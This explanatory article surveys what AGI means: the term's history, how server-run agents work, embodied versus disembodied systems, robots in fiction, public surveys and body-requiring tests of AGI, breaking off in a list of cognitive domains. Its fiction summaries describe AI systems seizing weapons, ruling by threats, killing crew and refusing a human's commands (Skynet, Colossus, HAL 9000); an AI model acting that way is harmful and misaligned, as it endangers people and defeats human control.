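# Definitions of AGI: humanlike robots and systems that run on data-centre servers

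## What do "AGI", "embodied" and "disembodied" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches human ability across a wide range of tasks. "Narrow" AI, by contrast, does one kind of thing, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which tasks AGI must be able to do, and much of the disagreement is about whether to include physical ones. Some people picture AGI as a robot that can walk into a kitchen and cook, while others picture a program in a data centre that does only non-physical tasks, such as writing, calculating and operating other software.

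An embodied system, such as a robot, senses and acts in the physical world through a body. A disembodied system has no body of its own; it takes in data and outputs text, code or commands. The best-known chatbots are disembodied and also server-bound, meaning they run in data centres and act through networks.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. He wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of goods by tiny machines that assemble matter piece by piece. Gubrud feared that factories able to copy themselves would set off an arms race too fast for diplomacy. He thought advanced AI could create the same danger, since it could automate military production even if the tiny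 machines never worked. In his view, people had always limited that production because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars.

Gubrud therefore defined AGI by the work it could take over. It would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, gather general knowledge and reason with it, and be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that otherwise needed a human intelligence. The definition does not require a human shape or consciousness, and he expected real systems to be "only roughly anthropomorphic". His examples include managing a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. Several of these are physical jobs, but the diggers and aeroplanes already exist, and Gubrud's AGI would supply the intelligence that a human operator used to provide. This makes it hard to classify as either a humanlike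 robot or a system that runs on data-centre servers.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes Gubrud's definition but drops the words "industrial or military" before "operations" without marking the cut. The omission obscures the physical side of the definition, which covered work in factories and on battlefields.

The term spread independently of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, two AI developers, needed a title for a book they were editing about systems with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. As Goertzel recalled in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, a 2011 blog post, the working title was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel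 did not love it but preferred it to "strong AI", partly because philosophers already used that phrase for a claim about whether machines have minds. He was pointed to Gubrud's paper only some years later.

Published dates for these events conflict. Goertzel dated Legg's suggestion to "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, dated it to 2001. Both dates are recollections from long afterwards, and nobody has produced the email. Goertzel remembered 2005 as the year of his and Pennachin's book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, but the publisher's record dates the hardcover to 30 November 2006 and the copyright to 2007, the year Burnell and colleagues cite.

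On Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), Legg said that he had meant "AGI" as the name of a field of study rather than a kind of machine. Then people online began asking when AGI would arrive, and the term came to refer to a thing, which needed a definition it did not have. Legg allowed that it was perhaps a mistake not to have supplied one.

The book did contain a loose description. In its opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel wrote of constructing "a software program" that could solve complex problems in many domains and control itself. To roughly emulate human intelligence, they wrote, it should solve problems without being confined to one subject, learn from its surroundings and from teachers, and get better at new kinds of problem with experience, but they did not list having a body.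 They also thought it unreasonable to expect a program without a human-like body to pass for a person in a conversation about ageing or having the flu, and they did not treat failing to do so as a lack of intelligence.

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gave a slightly different account. She said the term appealed to researchers frustrated with single-purpose projects such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, and that common definitions dropped the physical world only later. Pennachin and Goertzel, at least, had included little about the physical world to begin with.

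### What happens when someone uses a server-bound system

If someone asks an AI assistant on a phone to find and order a replacement dishwasher filter, the phone does very little of the work.

Long before the request, a company trains a model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the arithmetic they define turns input text into useful output text. To put the model into service, engineers copy the file of finished weights from storage into the memory of specialised chips in a data centre. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 500 gigabytes. That is more than a single chip usually holds, so the engineers split the model across several chips with fast links between them. The weights stay in memory between requests, and ordinary use does not change them.

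The phone sends the request over the internet to the company's servers. Software there adds standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools the model may use, then sends everything to a group of chips with spare capacity. The text becomes a string of tokens, each a word or part of a word with a number attached. The chips use these numbers and the model's weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the string and repeats the calculation.

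In the simplest arrangement, a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. Each round takes roughly two arithmetic operations, one multiplication and one addition, for every weight in use. If all 500 billion weights are used, that is about a trillion operations per token, or 300 trillion for the reply. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, which reduces the number of operations.

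So far the system has produced only text. To act, it produces text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives the details, such as a web search for the dishwasher's model number. A separate program, not the model, reads this text, runs the search and adds the results to the string, and the chips calculate again. By repeating this loop, the system can open a shop's website, compare prices and submit an order. A system that pursues a task in this way over many steps, responding to the results, is called an agent.

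"The AI" in this example is therefore more than the file of weights. Burnell and colleagues note that companies now deploy models together with instructions, tools and sometimes access to other AI systems, and they recommend testing the whole combination. They concede that, awkwardly, the intelligence a tester credits to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

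While one copy of the model orders the filter, others are drafting contracts and correcting code. The company can load the same file onto as many groups of chips as it can afford, and each group handles many requests at once. The copies have identical weights but process separate text, and nothing passes from one conversation to another unless other software carries it across. Gubrud pointed out in 1997 that nobody would have to educate each new machine for 20 years, that only manufacturing capacity would limit the numbers, and that "armies" of machines could work on one problem over a network. A robot's software is just as easy to copy, but someone has to build arms and legs for each new robot.

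### Is it humanlike, does it have a body, and where does it compute?

Whether a system is humanlike, whether it has a body and where its computer is located are separate questions, and real systems combine the answers in different ways. The contrast between a humanlike robot and a program on a server treats them as one question. People often picture the robot as looking human, having a body and carrying its computer in its head, and the program as having no human qualities or body and running in a data centre.

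Dai, Xiang and Yang (2026), in *6G Communication Networks Enabling Embodied Agents*, call an agent embodied only if it senses and acts through a real physical object, such as a robot arm or a driverless vehicle. Some other researchers include characters with simulated bodies in virtual worlds. Simulated bodies cannot move physical objects, so the narrower sense is the useful one for questions about work and physical danger. Dai and colleagues also exclude machines that repeat a fixed sequence of movements, because these cannot adapt to their surroundings.

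| System | Humanlike? | Has a body? | Where does the computation run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid directed by a language model in a data centre | In shape | Yes | Language model in the data centre, movement control on the robot |
| Robot arm with an on-board model | No | Yes | On the robot |
| Chatbot with a human name and personality | In manner | No | Data centre |
| Coding agent | No | No | Model in a data centre; the code it writes may run on the user's computer |

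The humanoid in the top row exists. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes a safety test for robots that work beside people, in which language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google directed a Unitree G1, a humanoid with dexterous hands. The models ran in the cloud and acted by calling tools, while a small computer on the robot handled perception and control. The robot's body was a tool for the models, as the web search was in the order for the dishwasher filter.

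Other researchers have used the same type of humanoid but run the computation in different places. In *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026), a G1 carried a Mac mini on its back, and only an optional planning model ran in the cloud. In *FRoM-W1* (2026), the main model ran on a workstation with two graphics cards and sent its output to the robot wirelessly. A language model doesn't always need a data centre either. One of those in the safety test ran on a single consumer graphics card, where it could also have served as a chatbot with no robot attached.

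The robot arm in the table is rarer than it may sound. Industrial arms mostly run on local programs, as Dai and colleagues report, but those programs carry out predefined tasks at a fixed station. An arm with a model on board can respond to a part that lies at an unexpected angle, so it counts as embodied in their sense, whether or not it looks human.

"Humanlike" is the most ambiguous of these terms. A humanoid robot can have a human shape but very little competence, and a chatbot can have a warm manner and a first name without matching people at most of what they do. The "general" in AGI refers to the range of tasks a system can perform, not its appearance or manner, so a coding agent with no face or name could be closer to AGI than either.

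"Disembodied" also misleads if it suggests something immaterial. A server-bound system runs on chips in a building that draws electricity and gives off heat, and a power failure or a severed cable can interrupt the service. The system also has physical effects. Dai and colleagues observe that disembodied agents can reach the physical world through intermediaries. For the dishwasher filter, the intermediaries are a shop's ordering software, a warehouse worker and a van driver, and the result is a filter delivered to a doorstep. If the shop were a mine or a munitions factory, the arrangement would be close to the one that worried Gubrud.

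## Why do people picture AGI as a humanlike robot?

Storytellers gave intelligent machines human bodies long before Mark Gubrud wrote about AGI in 1997. Servants made of gold appear in Homer's *Iliad*, and the word "robot" comes from a Czech play of 1920. Many people who study or report on AI think such stories taught the public to imagine it as a walking, talking machine. In surveys, a minority of people imagine it that way, and nobody has shown that fiction is the reason. Several of fiction's best-known machines have no human shape, including the AI that sends the Terminator.

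### Stories about humanlike robots

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), short for "Rossum's Universal Robots", is set in an island factory that makes artificial workers. Čapek's brother Josef suggested calling them robots, after *robota*, a Czech word for forced labour. The robots are made of flesh. The factory mixes a substitute for living matter in vats, spins it into nerves and veins, and assembles the parts into workers who look like people but cost far less to keep. A visitor named Helena mistakes a robot secretary for a woman and then mistakes the human managers for robots. The joke works on stage because actors play both. Robots take over the world's manual labour and soldiering, which gives them the means to kill almost everyone when they rebel. They spare one builder because he works with his hands, as they do. Helena has burned the only instructions for making more robots, so they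 seem bound to die out until two of them fall in love.

In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), a metal robot spends much of the story disguised as a woman named Maria, who preaches patience to a city's workers. The city's ruler wants to break their trust in her, so he orders an inventor to give the robot her face. The false Maria incites the workers to wreck the machines that keep the city running, which floods their own homes. An angry crowd burns the robot at the stake, and its skin gives way to metal. The robot does its damage by persuading people, so the plot depends more on its convincing face than on its strength.

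Isaac Asimov's robots, which appeared in magazines from 1940, are mostly workers made of metal, with built-in rules. A robot must not harm a person or let one come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect itself. Each rule gives way to the ones before it. In "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. They gave the order casually, and the pool is unusually dangerous for a robot, so at a certain distance the rules about obedience and self-protection balance, and Speedy runs in circles. One of the men then walks out into the deadly heat, and the rule about protecting people overrides the others, so Speedy carries him to safety. The plot would work with a robot that didn't look human, as long as its surroundings could destroy it and it could carry a man.

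In Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel* (1954), a roboticist explains why robots are built in human shape. He says that putting a brain into every tractor, reaper and car would cost far more than building one robot to run them all, and that people have already designed their tools for human bodies. This resembles Gubrud's idea of AGI as a replacement for the operator, except that Asimov's robot has to operate the machines physically.

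In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), an AI called Skynet sends a killer machine back from 2029 to murder the mother of a future resistance leader before he is born. The machine, called the Terminator, has a metal skeleton covered in living flesh. It needs the flesh because the time machine works only on living tissue, and because it has to pass for a man while it uses the phone book to look for her and walks into a police station. Its body also lets the film include a chase, which is easier to show than a decision inside a computer.

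Skynet is a military computer network. According to Reason's *The Terminator* (2024), it attacks humanity first with the world's nuclear weapons and only afterwards with an army of robots. The nuclear attack needs no humanlike machines. But the 1984 film explains Skynet in a few lines of dialogue and shows Arnold Schwarzenegger's robot for much of its running time, so audiences understandably remember the robot.

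### Reasons for the human shape

The simplest way to show an intelligent machine in a film or play is to cast a person. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a review by the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, gives this as one of three explanations for humanlike portrayals of AI. According to the review, viewers sympathise with the robots in the television series *Westworld* because human actors play them. The review also quotes the director Lana Wachowski's complaint that studios approve new films on the basis of past ones, and partly attributes the Terminator's long influence on how people see AI to this habit.

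Robots in short stories and novels, such as Asimov's, don't have to be played by actors, so their human shape needs another explanation. Authors have often imagined machines doing the work of servants, and it's natural to make the replacement look like the person it replaces. The Royal Society's reviewers call the *Iliad* the oldest known story of something like AI. In it, Hephaestus, the lame god of smiths, has attendants who look like living girls and have minds and voices. C-3PO, the golden robot in *Star Wars*, does the job of a human translator and diplomat. Čapek's factory sells humanlike workers to replace human ones.

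The reviewers also suggest that people, at least in the West, see humans as the most intelligent animals, so they give a human form to other intelligent beings they imagine, such as gods, angels and demons. This may well be true, but it is hard to test and doesn't explain the authors who imagined something else.

A related idea is that people readily see minds behind faces, and they don't need much of a face to do so. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and nearly all of the students described it as a story about characters who chased and fought one another. This habit helps explain why audiences accept a robot as a character, though it would lead them to accept a talking box almost as readily.

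A robot body doesn't have to be menacing or humanlike. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced the review, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat who is one of Japan's favourite fictional machines. According to the review, Japanese fiction also tends to give AI a body, but more often presents it as a friend or a tool.

### Stories about machines without human bodies

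Other writers imagined an intelligence that filled a network, a mountain or a ship. Medieval legends had already credited the scholars Roger Bacon and Robert Grosseteste with a bodiless bronze head that could answer any question. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909, though the Royal Society's reviewers give 1928, when it was reprinted in a book), people live alone in underground rooms and depend on a worldwide Machine for air, food and conversation. They come to worship it, and when it breaks down nobody knows how to repair it. The Machine has moving parts, including white tentacles that drag a man back underground after he escapes to the surface, but it looks nothing like a person. Forster needed something that everyone relied on for everything, and a single robot could not have filled that role.

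Of these machines, the one in Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) is probably the most like today's AI, which runs on servers. Every home has a "logic", a screen with a keyboard that connects to a central store of information, and people use it for news, calls and sums. Because of a manufacturing fault, one logic, called Joe, starts combining facts from the store and offers everyone answers to any question, including how to get away with murder. Joe stays in the house where it was installed. The repairman who tells the story can't get the central store switched off, because too much of daily life runs on it, so he has to track Joe down and disconnect it.

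In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, a computer inside a mountain is put in charge of America's nuclear missiles. Colossus discovers its Soviet counterpart, links up with it, and launches a missile when the two governments cut the connection. From then on it rules by threats and has people build whatever it wants. The plot depends on a machine that people can't easily destroy, and a walking robot would have been too easy to shoot.

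HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has a calm voice and a red camera lens, and its closest thing to a body is the spaceship it runs. It kills one astronaut with a remotely controlled pod, cuts off life support for three others in hibernation, and refuses to let the last one back into the ship. HAL is arguably embodied by Dai and colleagues' definition, because it senses and acts through a physical ship, even though it looks nothing like a person.

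Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) is about an AI without a body. A lonely man falls in love with Samantha, an operating system he hears through an earpiece. She arranges for a woman to stand in for her physically, but the evening goes badly. Later she admits that she is talking to 8,316 others while she talks to him, which a single humanlike robot could not do, and that she is in love with 641 of them.

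Someone whose ideas about AI all came from films could picture a ship's computer or a voice in an earpiece as easily as a humanlike robot. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, George Musser's September 2026 article in Scientific American, begins with the fictional machines HAL 9000 and Skynet.

### What people picture when they think of AI

The Royal Society's reviewers worried that an emphasis on humanoids was distorting public debate. Their evidence came from discussions at four workshops rather than from measurement. The workshops were held in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018, and their more than 150 participants included AI scientists, film and literature scholars, journalists and politicians. One speaker had analysed more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI. The analysis is useful evidence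 about films, but it doesn't show what viewers took from them.

An earlier survey for the Royal Society asked the public directly about their fear of AI, but not about its appearance. Rodriguez (2017) reported in *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* that Britons were more scared of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than in systems that predict crime or diagnose disease. A machine that moves around people may therefore be more alarming than a program, but a self-driving car is not humanlike.

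Asking people to describe AI in their own words is a better test of whether they picture a robot. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal did this in *Scary Robots* (2019), using an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. They asked the 85% who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 people who answered, 156 mentioned robots, which is 25% of those who answered and about 14% of everyone surveyed. Among those who answered, 42% described computers doing things like learning or making decisions.

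The researchers considered the robot answers less accurate and feared they would draw attention to armed robots and away from biased software. However, the 25% figure covers any mention of robots, so it would include people who were thinking of a factory arm or a robot vacuum cleaner as well as those thinking of the Terminator.

Americans gave a wider range of answers to a different question, which asked for the best metaphor for how AI works. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, put it to about 1,000 people a month through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. They collected 11,790 usable answers in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024, then used clustering software and their own judgement to sort most of them into 20 groups. Tools and brains were the most common, with 10% each, followed by search engines with 9%. Robots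 and assistants had 8% each. Some of the robot answers explicitly described a humanlike machine from science fiction, but others were closer to remarks about character, such as one that compared AI to a robot because it processes information and has no feelings.

People are much more likely to give AI a body when they have to draw it. In *How do employees imagine AI they want to work with* (2023), Straka, Koch and colleagues asked 174 working people to draw an AI they would like to work with. The participants mainly drew humanoid or robot-shaped figures, though some drew computer hardware, simple shapes or animals. This doesn't mean that most workers believe AI has a body. A language model has no visible shape, so the participants had to invent one, much as a film director does.

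In the Reuters Institute's *What’s wrong with the robots?*, Maggie Mustaklem, a design researcher at Oxford, compared putting a robot photograph on an article about language models to putting a picture of a pear on one about apples. According to the Royal Society's reviewers, British newspapers and websites are particularly likely to use the Terminator when they cover AI safety.

*The thousand faces of images in AI news* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used software to group similar pictures from AItopics, an online collection of AI news. Robots were the most common type of image, and they became more common between 2015 and 2019.

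In six national German newspapers and magazines, robots fell from 16% of the objects and people pictured with articles about AI in 2019 to 7% in the year from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Computers and their parts rose from 9% to 13%. People were the most common in both periods, at about 45%, and were usually the subjects of the article. Nearly all of the later robots were humanlike, but only 8% of the articles about chatbots and other generative AI carried a picture of one. Because the titles were printing far more about AI than before, the number of robots pictured still nearly doubled, from about 35 to 67.

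### Has using chatbots changed the picture?

*Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. If people pictured AGI as a humanlike robot because they lacked experience with real AI, that picture should be becoming less common.

The most recent figures fit that expectation. In *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues at the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. Of these, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. The share who named humanlike robots is smaller than 8%, because that category includes people who named *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

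This 8% isn't comparable with the 25% in the UK survey, so the difference doesn't show that fewer people now think of robots. Cave and colleagues counted every mention of robots in a longer description, whereas Gottfried and colleagues surveyed a different country and recorded only the first technology that people thought of. Gottfried and colleagues had also never asked the question before, so they have no earlier American figure for comparison.

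Cheng and colleagues did ask the same question repeatedly, and they found the opposite trend. Robot metaphors became more common between 2023 and 2024, as chatbots were spreading, and comparisons with computers and search engines became rarer. To measure how humanlike each metaphor was, the researchers had a language model fill the gap in sentences such as "___ is a teacher" and counted the metaphor as humanlike if "he" or "she" was more likely than "it". The share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34% over the period.

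Most of that change has little to do with bodies. Along with comparisons to robots, the fastest-growing were those to teachers and friends, which make sense for a program that answers questions in polite, fluent sentences. Chatbots may have made AI seem more humanlike in manner while making its shape less relevant. The trend rests on only 12 monthly samples, taken while the technology was changing quickly, so it can't show that using chatbots was the cause.

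For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 30 students in Budapest in 2021 and 2022, before generative AI became widespread, and another 30 in 2024 and 2025. None were studying technical subjects. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future involving AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what they really expected. In both sets of interviews, the students drew on science fiction for the bad future, and for many the first image came from *The Terminator*. One student interviewed in 2025 described people fighting robots amid flames, then said it was probably from a film whose title he didn't know.

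People may think of chatbots when they consider AI as it is, and of robots when they imagine it going badly wrong. That would make the Budapest interviews compatible with the Pew figures, but it is a guess, because the questions, countries and ages all differ, and Vicsek and Pinter mentioned robots in their questions. In all of this research, people also answered questions about AI in general, and someone who thinks of ChatGPT when asked about AI might still imagine a humanoid when asked about AGI.

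### Did fiction put the picture there?

Of the 622 people who described AI for Cave and colleagues, only 14 mentioned any fiction, which the researchers considered too few to draw conclusions from. People can absorb an image without remembering where it came from, like the student in Budapest with his forgotten film, so the low number does not necessarily mean that fiction has little influence. Three quarters of the students there did not like science fiction. Vicsek and Pinter point out that such images also reach people through stock photos, memes and conversation.

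To show that fiction has an effect, researchers need to vary people's exposure to it at random. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues did this with 1,936 American adults in March 2020 for *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021). Some participants saw pictures of a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, a robot villain from the *Avengers* films. Others saw friendly real robots, the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, or no pictures. The researchers also varied the text, so some people read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some that it could end humanity, some both and some neither. Everyone then rated their support for AI.

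The pictures alone made no clear difference to support for AI, but they had a small effect in combination with the text. On a scale from 0 to 4, support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains and read the gloomy sentence, and highest (2.70) among those who saw the voice assistants and read the hopeful one. People were randomly assigned to the pictures and sentences, so this is evidence of a causal effect. However, the study measured support for AI after a single glance at the pictures, and did not measure how people imagined AI.

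Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, ran an experiment with 1,000 Americans on opposition to autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots", and described it on the politics website Good Authority. Using the campaigners' phrase did not make people more hostile to the weapons. Answering questions about science fiction films first did not make most people more hostile either. People who had seen many such films were more opposed, and more so again if they answered the film questions first. Being reminded of the films may have caused this extra opposition, though only among fans. Fans' greater opposition overall is an association, and people who already distrust military technology may simply enjoy films that fit their views.

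Mental Floss's *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds* describes a study of 379 adults aged 60 to 86, in which those who could recall more robot films had more positive attitudes to robots. *The Terminator* was among the films named most often. This association doesn't show that the films improved people's attitudes, because people who like robots may be better at remembering them.

The experiments give little support to the idea that robot films turn the general public against AI, and they don't show whether the films taught people what AI looks like. A single session couldn't show that, because almost everyone who takes part has been seeing humanlike robots on screens and in advertisements since childhood, and no comparison group grew up without them.

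The influence may also run the other way, with writers turning existing fears into stories about robots. Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* soon after a world war. Its robots are cheap workers who also serve as soldiers, and he named them after forced labour. The World Economic Forum's *Return of the killer robots* (2019) includes *Metropolis* in a short history of killer robots on film, but says the film may be more about 1920s inequality than technology. Skynet's first weapon was the nuclear arsenal, which already frightened many people in 1984 for reasons unrelated to AI. If the fears came first, people who watch a lot of science fiction could be more worried about AI even if the films had no effect on them.

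Carpenter and Young found some support for this when they asked people to explain their opposition to autonomous weapons. Only a few mentioned science fiction. The rest gave moral and practical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill.

Older fears don't explain why people picture AGI as a humanlike robot, since a person can dread unemployment or nuclear war without picturing one. Fiction may have supplied the image without changing the worry much. The students in Budapest mostly used films as shorthand for problems they thought might arrive in a milder form. One of them mentioned *WALL-E*, a cartoon in which robots do everything and people lounge about, to explain her fear of no longer being useful.

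## Which definitions of AGI require a body?

A machine needs a body to pass the best-known practical tests of AGI, such as making coffee in a stranger's house. But most definitions published by AI companies and researchers since 2023 leave out physical ability. The disagreement is older than the term AGI and goes back to the Turing test, in which the judge cannot see the machine.

### Turing's typed test and Harnad's reply

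In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. In the version people usually cite, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, an addition problem and a chess problem.

Turing wrote that testing a machine through typed conversation drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities" of a person. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, and thought it as unfair to mark a machine down for losing a beauty competition as to mark a person down for losing a race against an aeroplane. But a typed test also leaves out physical skills, since a judge can ask the machine how to tie a shoelace but can't watch it tie one.

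Turing's test examines only what a machine types, but he left open the possibility that a body could help it learn. He ended the paper by suggesting two ways to start work on machine intelligence. One was to use an abstract activity, such as chess. The other was to give a machine the best sense organs money can buy and teach it English as one would teach a child. He thought people should try both.

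The Total Turing Test, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out in "Other Bodies, Other Minds" (1991), requires a body, unlike Turing's original test. A machine has to do everything a person can do in the world of objects and people, so naturally that people can't tell the difference. Harnad agreed with Turing that appearance should not count, but objected that Turing's test hid the machine's abilities along with its looks, since people do much more than exchange messages. People credit one another with minds based on everything they do, and Harnad saw no reason to judge machines on a narrower range of abilities.

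A system passes either test by resembling a person, which makes both tests awkward as definitions of AGI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that Turing's test often shows only how easy it is to fool people, and that language models already pass some versions of it. A robot that moved oddly could fail Harnad's test even if it could do every job.

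### Tests that need a body

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed the coffee test in 2010. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes it as a test in which a machine has to go into an average American home and make coffee. Vending machines have made coffee for decades, but this machine also has to find the kitchen, work out which appliance to use, look for the coffee and the mugs, and open a cupboard door that sticks. Much of this is recognition and planning, but a system that did both perfectly would still fail without a body to move through the house and handle objects.

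Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, suggested a test in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes in the same way as the human students and earns a degree. It is less clear that this test needs a body. A chemistry student has to handle glassware, but a philosophy student mostly has to read, write and argue. Many universities also teach whole degrees online, and a system without a body could do the work for one of those.

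In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks for AI: understanding a film, understanding a novel, working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Only the cooking task requires a body. Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet based on the list, in which AI had to manage at least three of the five tasks by 2029, so a system without a body could have met the condition. Morris and colleagues, who cite the list, treat it as requiring a body because of the cooking task, which is right only if a system has to pass all five.

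In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which AI programs would pass by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do. He suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs they could do acceptably. The jobs include roofing and nursing as well as bookkeeping, so a system with no body could score well above zero but never reach 100%. A score of 50% would not show whether the jobs machines could do were in offices or on building sites.

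People outside robotics can understand what it takes to pass these tests, which still influence how people measure AGI. For example, the forecasting website Metaculus includes a robot task in one of its AGI questions. Roboticists have recently written more detailed standards and given them separate names.

*Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) defines "Embodied AGI" as embodied AI that interacts in a human-like way and performs varied, open-ended tasks in the real world as well as people do. Wang and Sun describe five levels, modelled on the levels of driving automation. A level 1 robot does one kind of task, such as grasping objects. A level 2 robot can split an instruction into steps it already knows, such as grasping something and then cutting it. A level 3 robot handles very different kinds of task and adjusts as conditions change, but is unreliable on entirely new tasks. A level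 4 robot copes with a broad range of new tasks, and a level 5 robot can meet most of people's daily needs. Wang and Sun placed the robots of 2025 between levels 1 and 2.

Wang and Sun's top level, level 5, requires a capable body, human-like self-awareness and an understanding of social relationships. A robot that could do any household job but had no sense of its own identity would not reach level 5, so the scale partly measures how humanlike a robot is. Wang and Sun also describe Embodied AGI as the overlap between AGI and embodied AI, which makes sense only if some AGI could exist without a body.

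*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses the name "Physical AGI" for a system that would combine broad understanding and reasoning with reliable physical action. It would solve unfamiliar real-world problems in many domains about as well as capable people. It would not have to look human, and the laboratory's researchers want its skills to carry over from one kind of body to another.

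They would judge it on breadth, depth, plasticity and continuity. Breadth is the range of physical conditions in which the system works, and depth is how well it works in them. The researchers warn against measuring breadth by counting tasks, because many tasks with different names use the same grasp, while a small change in friction can require very different control. Plasticity is the ability to learn something new when existing skills are not enough, and continuity is the ability to keep what it has learned. Any human help counts against the system, so if one robot needs 200 demonstrations to open an unfamiliar drawer and another needs two, the second is more plastic even if both eventually open it equally well.

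This standard is stricter than Wozniak's coffee test. A robot might pass that test with a large set of kitchen skills that engineers prepared in advance, but Physical AGI has to extend its skills when they aren't enough for a task.

### A formula that ignores bodies

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any machine at all. In "Universal Intelligence" (2007), they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned the phrase into a formula:

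Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent, π, is whatever chooses the actions. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. Σ adds up the results for every environment that a computer could reproduce and whose total reward stays within the scale. The sum, Υ, is the agent's intelligence.

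The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of complexity. For example, an environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. If an agent expects a reward of 0.8 in the first and 0.5 in the second, its weighted rewards are 0.1 and about 0.0005. Real programs are far longer, but their weights are calculated the same way.

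The formula neither requires nor favours a body, because it treats actions and observations as symbols that pass between the agent and the environment. The symbols could stand for moves in a game of chess, or for motor commands and camera images in a kitchen. If the agent controls a robot, the robot's arm counts as part of the environment, because the agent is only the part that chooses what to do. A realistic kitchen has a minute weight because it takes a very long program to reproduce, but the same is true of an equally complex non-physical environment, such as a country's tax system.

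This neutrality makes the formula hard to apply. No general method can calculate K(μ) for every environment, and its value depends partly on the programming language used, so nobody can work out an exact score for a person, a robot or a chatbot. The formula also defines intelligence in general, without specifying a human-level score or the point at which a machine becomes AGI.

### Definitions that leave the body out

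Legg later worked with Morris and other colleagues at Google DeepMind on *Levels of AGI*, which defines AGI without requiring a body. The paper grades AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. To count as "Competent AGI", a system must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive (that is, non-physical) tasks.

The paper by Morris and colleagues sets out six principles for defining AGI. The third is to focus on cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not on physical tasks. They accept that physical ability would make a system more general, and that a machine might need a body to learn enough about the world to do some cognitive tasks. Even then, a body would be a means of reaching AGI and not part of its definition.

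Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, they turned to Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists have built from more than a century of test results. They divide general intelligence into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total:

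- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

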